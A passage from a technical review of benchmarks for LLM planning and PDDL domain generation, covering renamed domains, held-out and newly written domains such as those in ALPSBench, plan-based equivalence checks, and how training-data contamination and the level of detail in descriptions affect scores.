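Renaming lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 33 or 56 points, depending on the vocabulary. For o4-mini, names designed to mislead lowered the score hardly more than random English words did, and the untrained model's attempts at such names lowered it much less than either. The training made a bigger difference in a simple task about fetching a key and unlocking a door, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 73% with random words and 14% with the trained model's names.

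A benchmark with one fixed set of new names, like Mystery Blocksworld, can therefore make a model look better or worse by chance. Averaging over many vocabularies, as this study does, reduces that risk. The choice of names can also distort comparisons between studies. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports 99.1% for DeepSeek-R1 on plain Blocksworld and 43.3% on a renamed version, a larger drop than random words produced here.

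Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what the strange names originally meant. In a simple navigation task, it got most of them right, even for the vocabularies it had failed to plan with. When they rewrote the tasks using the model's own translation, it planned well again. Results for Blocksworld were similar, though its guesses were somewhat less accurate. So DeepSeek-R1 could often work out the meanings when asked to do only that, but didn't use this ability well while planning. Feedback also helped. With up to three attempts and a verifier's comments between them, it solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems even with the trained model's names.

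*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model with downloadable weights, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 40 | 27 | 25 | 19 | 15 | 16 |

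The model always attempted a plan, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring columns mean little. The overall fall from 67.5% to 40% is probably real, though, since the problems were identical throughout.

A score of 40% with every name replaced seems surprisingly high, since other ordinary models score near zero on Mystery Blocksworld. This is probably because the problems were easy. The researchers kept only problems that a simple search could solve in at most 12 steps. Of the 126 generated Blocksworld problems that passed this filter, half needed four steps or fewer, and in 15 the goal was already true at the start.

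Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. Their design rules out any change in the difficulty of the problems themselves, but it doesn't separate interpretation from memory, because the usual names would also help a model recall Blocksworld files and solutions from its training data.

### Arguments over renamed domains

Valmeekam and colleagues justify renaming by pointing out that, for a standard planner, the plain and renamed domains are essentially identical. They argue that a model that has understood the rules in its prompt should be able to apply them whatever the words are. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares Mystery Blocksworld to a wug test, in which psychologists show a child an invented creature called a "wug" and ask what two of them are called. A child who answers "wugs" must know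 the rule for plurals, because the child has never heard the word before.

Real planning files may be full of part numbers and abbreviations that mean nothing to an outsider. Obadinma and Zhu warn that a model that depends on meaningful names will be unreliable on such tasks.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* argues that changing a problem's words leaves its underlying rules unchanged. Its benchmark, CoPE, therefore adds a hand-written requirement to each problem, such as having to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, so that a memorised plan for the original problem may no longer work. Adding one such sentence often halved the scores. This method changes more than renaming does, but it has a similar weakness, because an extra requirement usually makes the problem harder even for a model with no memory of the original. Designers can also avoid the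 old rules by writing new domains.

A second objection is that renamed tasks are unnatural. Hardly anyone would ask a robot to stack blocks by talking about provinces and pain, and such wording can trigger the safety filter on Gemini 1.5 Pro, causing failures unrelated to planning. Random strings avoid the filter but are just as unlike an ordinary request.

Classical planners ignore names, so renaming leaves a problem solvable and exactly as difficult for a search program. This makes renaming a fair test of whether a language model can replace a classical planner on any PDDL file. But it doesn't show that a drop in the model's performance comes from memorisation, because renaming may also prevent the model from using its knowledge of the world, which classical planners don't have.

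The CoPE researchers also tested a renamed Blocksworld and took the large drop in direct planning performance as a sign of "some extent of memorization". For the reasons above, memorization is only one possible explanation. Renaming hardly affected domain generation when they added no extra requirement. Their description spelled out the preconditions and effects, so the model could mostly copy them into PDDL under the new names without needing memory or common sense. When they combined renaming with an extra requirement, the domain-generation scores fell by two thirds or more.

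### The 2023 conclusion that language models cannot plan

The 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues became a standard reference for the view that language models can't plan. Its main finding was that GPT-4 produced valid plans for only about 12% of problems on average across the domains. The study has held up well as a description of the models of the time. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 problems, with or without renaming.

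The study's conclusion has not held as a prediction about language models in general. The study explained the failures partly by saying that language models cannot do combinatorial search, which means systematically trying many possible sequences of actions. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the same 360 problems, and GPT-5 once wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps for the lift domain. Whether or not these models search as a planner does, they now find plans that were far beyond GPT-4.

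Newer models also depend less on names. When random strings replaced the names, GPT-4 lost 94% of its Blocksworld successes in 2023 and o1-preview lost 62% in 2024, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 9% in Blocksworld and 6% across all eight domains. The problems and prompts differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the decline in losses is hard to doubt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were compared on the same test, lost 100% and 26%.

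Valmeekam and colleagues were therefore right that GPT-4's planning depended heavily on familiar words, and to be suspicious of its Blocksworld score. The strongest models now do much better on the same test. The newest renaming studies provide little evidence of how large this improvement is, because they mostly use older models. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues tested a model from 2024, and a month later Obadinma and Zhu published results for models from 2025.

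## Tests on domains the model has not seen

A model can't recognise a domain it has never seen, though it may recognise an old one under new names. The planning competition originally worked on this principle. Katz and colleagues explain that competitors submitted their planners before the organisers ran them on unfamiliar problems, so every competition needed new domains. Some of these domains targeted a known weakness. Gripper, for example, is an easy task, but its interchangeable balls produce huge numbers of equivalent states, and planners that simply searched forwards wasted time on them. Researchers have reused Gripper ever since, so it is now among the most familiar domains.

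### Three ways to choose a held-out domain

Researchers can choose a domain published after the model's training cut-off or one so obscure that it has probably not been widely copied, or they can write one themselves.

| Choice | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published after the cut-off | The published file and all later copies and solutions | Earlier drafts, similar older domains, an inaccurate cut-off date |
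| Obscure | Nothing for certain, though many copies are unlikely | A stray copy, or explanations of the same idea in another form |
| Written for the test and kept private | The file itself, for every model | Similar older domains, leaks through prompts |

*ResearchBench* (2025), a test of scientific discovery, shows how to use training cut-off dates. It lists a date for every model except Qwen Plus, from October 2023 for GPT-4o to July 2024 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because some of these dates fall in the middle of the year its test material comes from, it repeats every task on a stricter set from after July 2024. The scores barely change, which it takes as a sign that it has avoided contamination. The comparison means little for GPT-4o, since both sets are later than its cut-off. Only the models with cut-offs in 2024 could have seen part of the first set but none of the stricter one.

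Obscurity is the weakest of the three criteria, because nobody can confirm it without searching the training data. Mathematicians had studied the graph puzzle in the NL2Plan study, for instance, for a decade before anyone wrote it in PDDL.

None of the three rules out a close relative in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such relatives are easy to miss even with all the data at hand. The most similar passage was a true duplicate in content for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, and most of the others had a duplicate further down the list. A designer who checks only the nearest match to a new domain could therefore still miss a close relative.

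"Unseen" sometimes means only that researchers left a domain out of their own fine-tuning. Belcamino and colleagues' model scored zero on two such domains, Rover and Briefcase, but both are public and may have been in the model's earlier training data. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports a much smaller drop with a similar design. Its trained model decides which of 21 specialised agents should work on a task next, rather than writing plans itself. When the researchers left four of eleven domains out of training, success on those four stayed within about 5 percentage points of the trained domains on PlanBench-style tasks and within about 8 on classical ones. The largest drops were on Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed version of Logistics. Choosing which agent should repair a faulty file probably carries over between domains more easily than writing a plan.

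### ALPSBench

*ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey, Muise and Zhu, ICAPS 2026) is the largest set of hand-written domains for testing language models. It has 24 domains, including Campfire, PizzaMan and Watersupply, and tests domain generation. The model writes the actions in PDDL, and the researchers compare them with a private reference domain.

The designers set six rules for each domain. It must pass a syntax check, have at most 40 predicates and 20 actions, fit into 5,000 tokens, and come with problems that a planner can solve. Its names must be clear, which excludes vocabularies like that of Mystery Blocksworld. It must also have its own dynamics, so an old domain with a new theme doesn't count as novel. Universal terms such as "pick-up" are allowed.

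The novelty rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much a new domain must differ from existing ones. The designers describe the dynamics of their easiest domains as typical of well-known planning benchmarks. RoboDelivery, one of these easy domains, is about a robot delivering packages, much like Logistics.

The domains fall into three tiers of eight.

- **Easy** domains have simple actions that follow one another in a line.
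- **Medium** domains add resources that run out, goals that interfere with each other, and spatial reasoning, such as keeping track of how a die has been turned.
- **Hard** domains use features of PDDL that the older benchmarks mostly avoid, such as effects that occur only under certain conditions and rules that cover every object of a type.

The test included nine models. The strongest were GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and the weakest was Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023. The models wrote the actions in one of three ways: each action separately, all at once, or one after another with the option to revise earlier ones. A syntax checker then returned error messages for up to three rounds of correction.

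### Bare names and one-line summaries

The researchers described each action at three levels of detail. In the domain Firefighter, where firefighters clear debris and rescue people, the action "pickup-debris" looks like this:

| Level | What the model learns about the action |
|---|---|
| Skeleton | Its name, and that it involves a person and a location |
| Base | Also, that a firefighter lifts debris at the location |
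| Flipped | Also, that there must be debris at the location and the person must not already be carrying any |

The third level is called "flipped" because it names the preconditions that the action makes false. For example, once the firefighter has lifted the debris, the debris is no longer at the location.

Bare names did about as well as summaries. The table gives averages over the nine models when they wrote one action after another. Precondition and effect scores fall when a model leaves something out or adds something wrong, and a file that doesn't parse scores zero.

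| | Skeleton | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Files that parse | 84% | 85% |
| Score for preconditions | 58% | 56% |
| Score for effects | 64% | 63% |

The designers conclude that models can infer a great deal from an action's name. That is plausible for a name like "light-fire", but the models were given far more than names. At every level, the prompt also included a summary of the whole domain and an explanation of every type and predicate. A model that sees the predicates "debris-at" and "carrying-debris" next to the action "pickup-debris" needs little further explanation to infer that a firefighter lifts debris.

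With the flipped descriptions, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 66% to 81% for preconditions and from 72% to 96% for effects, but the comparison isn't fair because the flipped results apparently leave out the eight hard domains. The shares of files that parse are all multiples of one sixteenth for the flipped descriptions and of one twenty-fourth for the other two, which suggests that the flipped descriptions were scored on 16 domains instead of 24. Some of the rise must come from dropping the hardest third of the test.

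### Testing whether two domains are equivalent

*ALPSBench* also uses plans to test whether a generated domain describes the same world as the reference domain, because comparing the two files line by line can't show this. It has two problems for each domain. The planner K\* finds the 100 best plans for each problem, once with the generated domain and once with the reference domain. VAL then checks every plan from each domain against the other domain. The two domains count as equivalent only if all the plans pass.

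The two directions catch opposite mistakes. If a generated Blocksworld domain omits the "clear" condition, as in the earlier example, it leads to plans that fail in the reference domain. If the model instead adds a needless condition, such as allowing the hand to put a block down only when another block is already on the table, some correct plans from the reference domain will fail in the generated one.

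The test covers only a limited number of plans, so it can miss a mistake in an action that neither problem requires. It is otherwise strict, because a single rejected plan fails the whole domain.

GPT-5-mini got the best result, with 5 of the 16 easy and medium domains equivalent to the reference. It had bare names and wrote all the actions at once. When it wrote them one after another, it got 4 of 16, with or without summaries. Yet 96% to 100% of its files parsed, and most models produced domains in which a planner could find some plan, so the fact that a file runs is evidently little reason to think its rules are right.

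A low count is less surprising given that errors add up across a domain. If a model gets each action exactly right 85% of the time, it gets all seven actions of a typical domain right only about a third of the time. Some failures may also come from gaps in the action summaries. The summary of "pickup-debris", for example, does not specify whether a firefighter who is carrying a person may also lift debris. Forbidding this is reasonable, but a model that does so fails the test if the reference domain allows it.

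K\* can't handle the PDDL features in the hard tier, so for that tier the researchers used four problems per domain and compared one plan from each side. This test is much easier to pass, but the best model on it, GPT-OSS 120B, still produced matching results on only 34% of the problems. The most common fault was a domain that allowed actions it should have ruled out, usually because the model had left out a precondition.

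Models were also poor at noticing such omissions. In a second part of the benchmark, the researchers inserted errors into actions from the medium domains and asked the models to find them. Without worked examples, the models identified the wrongly added predicate 55% of the time and the missing predicate 45% of the time. When asked only whether an action contained an error, they missed 50 of 432 faulty actions and wrongly flagged 189 of 648 correct ones. A model reviewing its own domain would therefore overlook some gaps and wrongly change a fair number of correct actions.

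These results are probably well below what the best current models can do. Most of the nine models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers capped the models' reasoning at 8,192 tokens. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use eight times as many.

The benchmark contains no older domains, so it also can't measure how much memory helps on them. The designers mention that chatbots now often reproduce all of Blocksworld or Gripper without being asked, which suggests that the same models would have done better on those two. Running the equivalence test on them would have taken little effort and provided a comparison for the 5 out of 16 result.

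### Two new domains beside three old ones

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) tested direct planning in three old domains, Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics, and two created for the study. In LoadBalancing, an operator assigns batches of internet traffic, called buckets, to servers. Each server has limited capacity and must be on, in the right region and running the right service. In Hospital, staff admit, transfer and discharge patients. Each patient needs a bed in a particular ward, some need isolation, and a bed must be cleaned between patients.

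The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. According to *ResearchBench*, GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in June 2024, so neither can contain files published in October 2026.

In the three old domains, the researchers replaced object names with random strings, so that "airplane_1" became "air_4f77ec". They kept the action names because they wanted to test planning in ordinary language. The renaming does little to disguise the domains. Katz and colleagues point out that two problems differing only in their object names share the same solution strategy, and anyone who reads "stack" and "unstack" will think of Blocksworld. The researchers say only that the renaming reduces the advantage of familiarity.

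Each domain had eight solvable tasks. In the offline tests, a model received a full English description of the rules and wrote a complete plan, using one of six prompting methods. In the online tests, it acted step by step through a set of tools, and a single illegal action ended the attempt. The table shows the average success over all models and methods.

| Domain | Average length of shortest plan | Offline | Online | Best single set-up, offline |
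|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (old) | 8.5 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Gripper (old) | 16.3 | 46% | 38% | 100% |
| Logistics (old) | 37.5 | 30% | 15% | 100% |
| LoadBalancing (new) | 4.9 | 56% | 34% | 88% |
| Hospital (new) | 6.6 | 28% | 11% | 50% |

The new domains were not systematically harder than the old ones. Offline, LoadBalancing was the easiest of the five domains and Hospital the hardest, and the two new domains averaged 42%, compared with 36% for the three old ones.

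Memory may still have helped in the old domains. The plans in the new domains are far shorter, which could have hidden a drop in score caused by novelty. Logistics needs 37.5 steps on average, and a model that had never encountered it might have scored much lower than 30%. Blocksworld and Hospital are the closest pair in plan length and have almost the same score, but eight tasks in each domain are too few to show whether memory helped.

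Plan length is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. One Hospital task needs only six steps, but none of the 24 combinations of model and prompting method solved it offline. The best combination solved every Logistics task, including one that needs 63 steps. Long Logistics plans repeat the same routine for each package, whereas a short Hospital plan may require moving one patient to make room for another.

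The two unsolvable tasks in each domain are another possible check on memory. The researchers made them by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by asking for a tower of blocks that loops back on itself. A model that follows a familiar method without checking the goal will still produce a plan. In Blocksworld, the models failed to recognise an impossible task in all 48 offline attempts. They did little better elsewhere, and almost never answered that a task was impossible, whether or not they knew the domain. Offline, they recognised about 10% of the impossible tasks in the old domains and 8% in the new ones, and they wrongly gave up only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

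Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out models trained for long reasoning because the prompting methods they examined were designed for older models. Their scores therefore don't indicate what current models can do.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

As with Household and the graph puzzle, a lower score on a new domain may only mean that the domain is harder. An equal score is also ambiguous, because the new domain may be easier, which would hide any advantage the model gets from remembering the old one. The comparison works only if the two domains are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither.

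*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) dealt with this problem for GSM8k, a widely used set of arithmetic exercises, by testing models on GSM1k, a new set that people wrote to match GSM8k's spread of difficulty. Some models did clearly worse on the new set. Xwin-Math-7B fell from 52.9% to 42.8%, while Llama 2 70B, which had nearly the same score on GSM8k, fell only from 53.8% to 51.6%. This comparison is useful even if the sets are imperfectly matched, because both models took the same two tests, and a slightly harder new set can't easily explain why Xwin-Math-7B's score fell almost five times as far.

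Planning researchers could match domains on the number of actions in the domain, the length of the shortest plan, and the effort a planner needs to find that plan. The first LoadBalancing task shows why one of these measures isn't enough. Two servers are on, each handling one bucket, and a third bucket is waiting. The goal is to have all three buckets on the first server and the second server off. The shortest plan takes four steps: remove the bucket from the second server, assign it to the first server, assign the waiting bucket to the first server, and switch off the second server.

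The table compares this task with the three-block problem from the beginning of the report. It gives the number of states reachable in fewer steps than the shortest plan, as a simple measure of effort. A planner that explores the nearest states first has to go through all of these before it can find a solution.

| | Three blocks | LoadBalancing task | Simplified server task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the domain | 4 | 6 | 4 |
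| Steps in the shortest plan | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| States to get through first | 18 | 61 | 17 |

The LoadBalancing task has a shorter plan but requires more than three times as much search. If a model solved only one of the two tasks, nobody could tell whether familiarity, plan length or search caused the difference.

The last column shows a task adjusted to match the three-block problem. It leaves out the two actions for starting and stopping services. It has two buckets, both on the second server, and the first server starts switched off. The goal is to move both buckets to the first server and switch off the second. A plan now has to switch on the first server, remove and reassign each bucket, and switch off the second server. The task does not involve blocks, but it is almost the same as the three-block problem on all three measures.

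A real test would need many such pairs, and the measures have to suit the task. Katz and colleagues warn against relying on the number of objects. In a Blocksworld test with up to 20 blocks but no plan longer than ten steps, a plan can move at most five blocks, because each move takes two steps. They also note that problems that are hard for a planner seeking the shortest plan can be very easy for one that accepts any plan. Search effort can be meaningfully compared only when it is measured with the same search method. An existing tool that automatically adjusts the size of problems to challenge current planners could do much of the matching.

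For domain generation, plan length hardly matters, and the number of actions can be a misleading measure of difficulty. The hard domains in *ALPSBench* have about five actions on average, and the easy ones have about six. The hard domains are hard because of the kinds of rules they contain, so a matched pair of domains should have similar numbers of preconditions and effects and use the same PDDL features.

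Even a well-matched pair of domains can differ in ways that don't affect a planner. Tasks about servers and tasks about blocks require different common knowledge, and language models have more trouble with some kinds of task than planners do. Researchers could check a match by giving both tasks to people who know neither domain. They could also follow the arithmetic study and compare models instead of domains. For example, Household became public in May 2023. If models trained after that date improved more on Household than on a matched unpublished domain, exposure would be the most likely reason.

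### How long a new domain stays new

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched three large collections of web text, which end in 2020, 2022 and January 2025, for items from well-known benchmarks. Newer benchmarks were absent from the earlier collections and gradually appeared in later ones. But for most benchmarks, the 2025 collection contained fewer items than the 2022 one, probably because it is a single crawl of the web, while the 2022 collection draws on a decade of crawls. The search found only exact matches, so the true overlap is probably larger.

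Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues printed the PDDL for LoadBalancing and Hospital in an appendix, with sample problems and solutions. This lets other researchers check the work, but it also means the domains are new only to models trained before October 2026.

*ALPSBench* proposes three protections. The first is to publish the English descriptions but keep the reference domains private. Researchers would run their models on the descriptions and send the results to a server for scoring. The server was still under development when the paper came out.

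Keeping the test files private has several drawbacks. Somebody has to maintain the server for years. Outsiders can't check the reference domains for mistakes, which are common in the planning literature. Teams can also submit repeatedly and keep whatever raises their score, which turns the hidden domains into development domains.

The files are also not fully private, because the companies behind the commercial models tested have received eight of the reference domains. In the part of the benchmark where models look for errors, each prompt contains a domain's full PDDL, and the researchers sent those prompts to the models over the internet. Whether this matters depends on what the companies keep and train on. Testing direct planning also reveals the domain, because a model can't plan in it without being given the rules.

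The second protection is to add new domains regularly, as the planning competition does. Tantakoun and colleagues also call for this in their survey and suggest building on the tool in *PDDLFuse* (Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli, 2024), which automatically generates new planning domains with adjustable difficulty. That would take much less work than writing domains by hand, since the medium domains in *ALPSBench* took many rounds of revision. But anyone can train a model on the output of a public generator, just as they can with Blocksworld problems. New scores also can't be compared with earlier ones unless each edition keeps some of the old domains or matches the new ones to them.

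The third protection is a watermark, a distinctive pattern hidden in the files. If a new model reproduces the pattern, its training data must have included the files. The designers plan to combine this with the text-matching probe from Text2World and use the result to decide whether a model may take part. A watermark reveals a leak only after it has happened, and only if the model can reproduce the text. If someone wrote their own PDDL version from a public description and posted it, that version would not contain the watermark.

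Designers could also test for contamination by writing a set of domains, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The random split makes the halves roughly equal in difficulty, so if later models do better on the published half, exposure to it during training is the likely cause. This test needs many domains. With the 24 in *ALPSBench*, a model would have to solve something like 10 of the 12 published domains and only 5 of the 12 private ones before chance became an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.045, one-sided Fisher's exact test).

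## Experiments that vary how much the description gives away

The difficulty of generating a domain depends largely on how much detail the description contains. A model given every precondition and effect only has to translate English into PDDL, while a model given only the setting and the actions has to work out the rules. Researchers can therefore keep a domain fixed, remove detail from the description and see how far the score falls. But a model that has memorised the domain can fill the gaps from memory, so a small drop doesn't necessarily show that it can work out the rules.

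### One action at four levels of detail

Blocksworld's pick-up action, shown in PDDL at the beginning of the report, has three preconditions and four effects. The table lists four descriptions of the action and how many of these seven facts each one leaves out, assuming that "pick up" implies that the hand ends up holding the block.

| Level | Description | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The hand can pick up a block if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block and is no longer empty, and the block is neither clear nor on the table. | 0 |
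| Partial | The hand can pick up a block from the table if nothing is on top of it. | 4 |
| One line | The hand picks up a block from the table. | 5 |
| Name only | pick-up | 6 |

With the **full** description, the model needs to know PDDL but nothing about blocks, so it could do the same task with the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld.

With the **partial** description, the model has to add that the hand must be empty, which follows if it assumes a gripper that holds one thing at a time. It also has to add three facts that become false. Two are obvious, since a block in the hand is no longer on the table and the hand is no longer empty. The third is a convention. The standard file makes the held block not clear, even though common sense suggests that a block with nothing on top of it is clear. Stacking requires a held block and a clear block to put it on, so if the held block counted as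 clear, the robot could stack it on itself. A model can work this out from the stack action or remember it from the file.

With **one line**, the model must also infer whether the robot can lift a block that has others on top. With the **name only**, the description doesn't specify whether "pick-up" covers lifting a block off another block, though "unstack" elsewhere in the list suggests that it doesn't.

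A model that has memorized the standard file can write the same seven facts at every level of description. If its score stays flat as the description shrinks, it may be inferring the missing details or recalling them. To tell which, researchers need to repeat the comparison in an unfamiliar domain of similar difficulty. If removing detail lowers the score much more there, the model is probably filling the gaps in the familiar domain from memory.

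*SPAR* (2025), a study of domain generation for flying robots, calls an action description incomplete if it doesn't state every precondition and effect one by one. By that definition, the last three levels are all incomplete. But many prompts, such as those in *ALPSBench*, also list the predicates, and that list already shows the model which facts matter.

### Three kinds of description in 2024

*Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic test of the effect of detail. It used nine domains. Five are old competition domains: Blocksworld, Gripper, Logistics, Miconic and Depot, which combines stacking with deliveries. Forest and Delivery date from 2022. Heavy and Trackbuilding appeared after the models were trained. In Heavy, an agent packs a box according to the items' weight. In Trackbuilding, which the researchers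 wrote themselves, the agent lays a path for a train.

They described each action in three ways:

- **Base** descriptions give the action's name, its parameters and one line about what it does, such as a hand unstacking block x from block y.
- **Flipped** descriptions, which *ALPSBench* later adopted, add the preconditions that the action makes false. For unstacking, these are that x is clear, x is on y and the hand is empty.
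- **Random** descriptions add the same number of facts, drawn at random from the preconditions and effects.

The random version controls for the number of facts given. If flipped descriptions had helped more than random ones, the choice of facts would have mattered too.

The flipped rule gives away more in some domains than in others. In Blocksworld, every precondition of every action becomes false when the action happens, so a flipped description lists them all. In Logistics, a truck and a package must be in the same place before loading. Loading moves the package but not the truck, so the description leaves out the condition on the truck's location.

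The models were StarCoder, which specialises in programming, and six versions of Llama 2. Each prompt contained three examples from other domains and the full list of allowed predicates with explanations. The model wrote a single action, and the researchers put it into the otherwise correct reference domain. They then tested plans from the original domain in the altered one and vice versa, as *ALPSBench* later did, using up to 100 plans for each of two simple problems. An action passed if all the plans worked. The table shows the results for base descriptions.

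| Model | Usable PDDL | Planner found no plan | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63% | 47% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45% | 24% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 59% | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 51% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 44% | 25% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 78% | 39% | 21% |
| StarCoder | 79% | 51% | 12% |

The best model almost always wrote usable PDDL, but only a quarter of its actions preserved the original rules. That rate is for single actions, with the rest of the domain already correct. If the same rate applied independently to each of Blocksworld's four actions, only about one domain in 260 would be entirely correct.

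Extra detail made little difference. The Llama models did about as well with base descriptions as with the other two kinds, and only StarCoder improved, by around 10%. Oswald and colleagues suggest that the flipped descriptions added too few facts to matter. Every prompt also included the predicate list, which probably helped keep the differences small.

The study could have tested for memorization because it used old and new domains and descriptions at three levels of detail. But its main results combine all nine domains, so they don't show whether the models relied more on detail in Heavy and Trackbuilding than in Blocksworld.

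### Templated and natural wording

Cassie Huang and Li Zhang gave the models a harder task in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*. The models had to write the whole domain and the problem file from only an English description and the names and parameters of the actions, without a predicate list or worked examples. A planner then used these files to look for a plan, and VAL checked the plan against the reference files.

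The researchers used three styles of description, with 100 problems per domain. The **heavily templated** style puts PDDL into English, listing what must be true before each action and what becomes true or false afterwards. The **moderately templated** style comes from PlanBench and explains most of the same rules in ordinary sentences. For the **natural** style, GPT-4o wrote and reworded descriptions, which the researchers checked by hand. These explain the game in general terms and leave out what a person would take for granted. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved by writing PDDL.

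| Model | Blocksworld: heavy | Moderate | Natural | Logistics: heavy | Moderate | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 67 | 60 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 70 | 68 | 47 | 39 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 64 | 73 | 9 |

The weaker models could translate a full description of Blocksworld but almost always failed with a natural one. When the description was natural, the stronger models kept most of their score in Blocksworld but lost nearly all of it in Logistics. DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld score hardly changed with the wording.

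Wording mattered much less when the same models wrote plans directly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91 Blocksworld problems from natural descriptions and 86 from heavily templated ones, while o3-mini solved 87 and 96. The models evidently understood the natural text well enough to plan from it, but had more trouble turning it into complete PDDL.

GPT-4o's drop in Blocksworld, from 89 to 60, came mostly from mistakes in the problem file, not from a failure to infer preconditions. Huang and Zhang examined 20 of its failures with natural wording and found mistakes in the problem file in 18 and in the domain in only two. The templated problems list which blocks are clear and state that the hand is empty. The printed natural example omits both, so the model has to add these facts to the starting state. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, made errors in the domain in all 20 of its failures.

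In Logistics, the natural wording often led to files that worked but had different rules from the reference. The planner found plans for 51 problems using DeepSeek-R1's files, but VAL accepted only nine of those plans. With heavily templated descriptions, VAL accepted all 64 plans. Some of the rejected plans surely came from real mistakes, but others may have come from reasonable domains that differed from the reference. In nine of the 20 GPT-4o Logistics failures examined, at least one action lacked a parameter. VAL rejects an action with the wrong number of objects even if its rules make sense.

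Huang and Zhang tested the other two domains only with heavy templates. The Mystery Blocksworld results confirm that full descriptions reduce the task to translating text into PDDL. There, o3-mini solved 95 problems, about the same as on ordinary Blocksworld, and GPT-4o solved 70, though it solved none when it wrote the plans itself. The small Gemma 2 9B solved 99 problems in Mystery Blocksworld but only 10 in Blocksworld. Perhaps familiar words led it to depart from the text, though the two sets also contain different problems. In Barman, which has 12 actions and 13 predicates, the models solved almost nothing even with full descriptions. DeepSeek-R1 solved two problems by writing PDDL, and GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none.

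The comparison changes several things at once. All the problems in a templated set share one description of the domain, while the natural set has 100 different descriptions, which vary in how much they reveal. One explains that the arm can move only the top block of a stack and hold only one block at a time. Another lists only the legal moves and never mentions an arm. The natural set therefore mixes at least two of the four levels above, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from missing facts and how much from less regular sentences.

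### Newer models

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use only one level of detail in their descriptions. Text2World, for example, always leaves out preconditions and effects, and Hu and colleagues found that most of the models' errors were missing preconditions or effects.

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu gave the Text2World descriptions to nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. When the models wrote one action at a time and could correct syntax errors, they averaged 64% for preconditions and 70% for effects. No model scored above 71% for preconditions with any of the study's three methods. The researchers attribute this to how people ordinarily describe actions. People tend to state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit, as in "The robot picks up a block", which gives an effect but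 no precondition.

The descriptions that Liu and colleagues used for their ten competition domains in November 2026 don't list preconditions and effects, but they do describe how each action changes the state. This reveals any precondition that the action makes false, much as a flipped description does. In one attempt, the domains GPT-5-mini wrote solved 71% of the test problems on average, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's solved 53%. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step about the same text, the averages rose to 84% and 86%. In Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches, the scores rose from 27% and 0% to 100% for both models. So either the descriptions contained enough information for most domains, or reasoning helped the models remember what was missing. All ten domains are old, and the study has no version with full descriptions for comparison.

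Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, came closest to repeating the 2024 experiment. They wrote a simple and a detailed description of each of eight domains. The simple description of pick-up is a single line, while the detailed one gives all three preconditions. The detailed version also reveals rules through the predicates, such as that only clear blocks can be moved. It is still incomplete, because its description of stacking omits that the stacked block becomes clear again.

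GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek's chat model each wrote every domain ten times from each description, but the published scores average the new domains with the others. As in 2024, the researchers could show whether detail in the description matters more in new domains by separating the results they already have.

Their experiments with feedback do provide a hint. After the model wrote a domain, a program gave it feedback on plans that should have worked but didn't, or on actions missing from a plan. This information came from the reference domain, so it could fill gaps in the description. The table shows GPT-5-mini's average score in the two-way plan check, without feedback and with the most elaborate method, which combined both kinds of feedback with a search over different corrections.

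| Domain | Status | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | famous | 80% | 72% |
| Miconic | famous | 72% | 70% |
| Bloxorz | new | 40% | 82% |
| Checkers | new | 42% | 68% |

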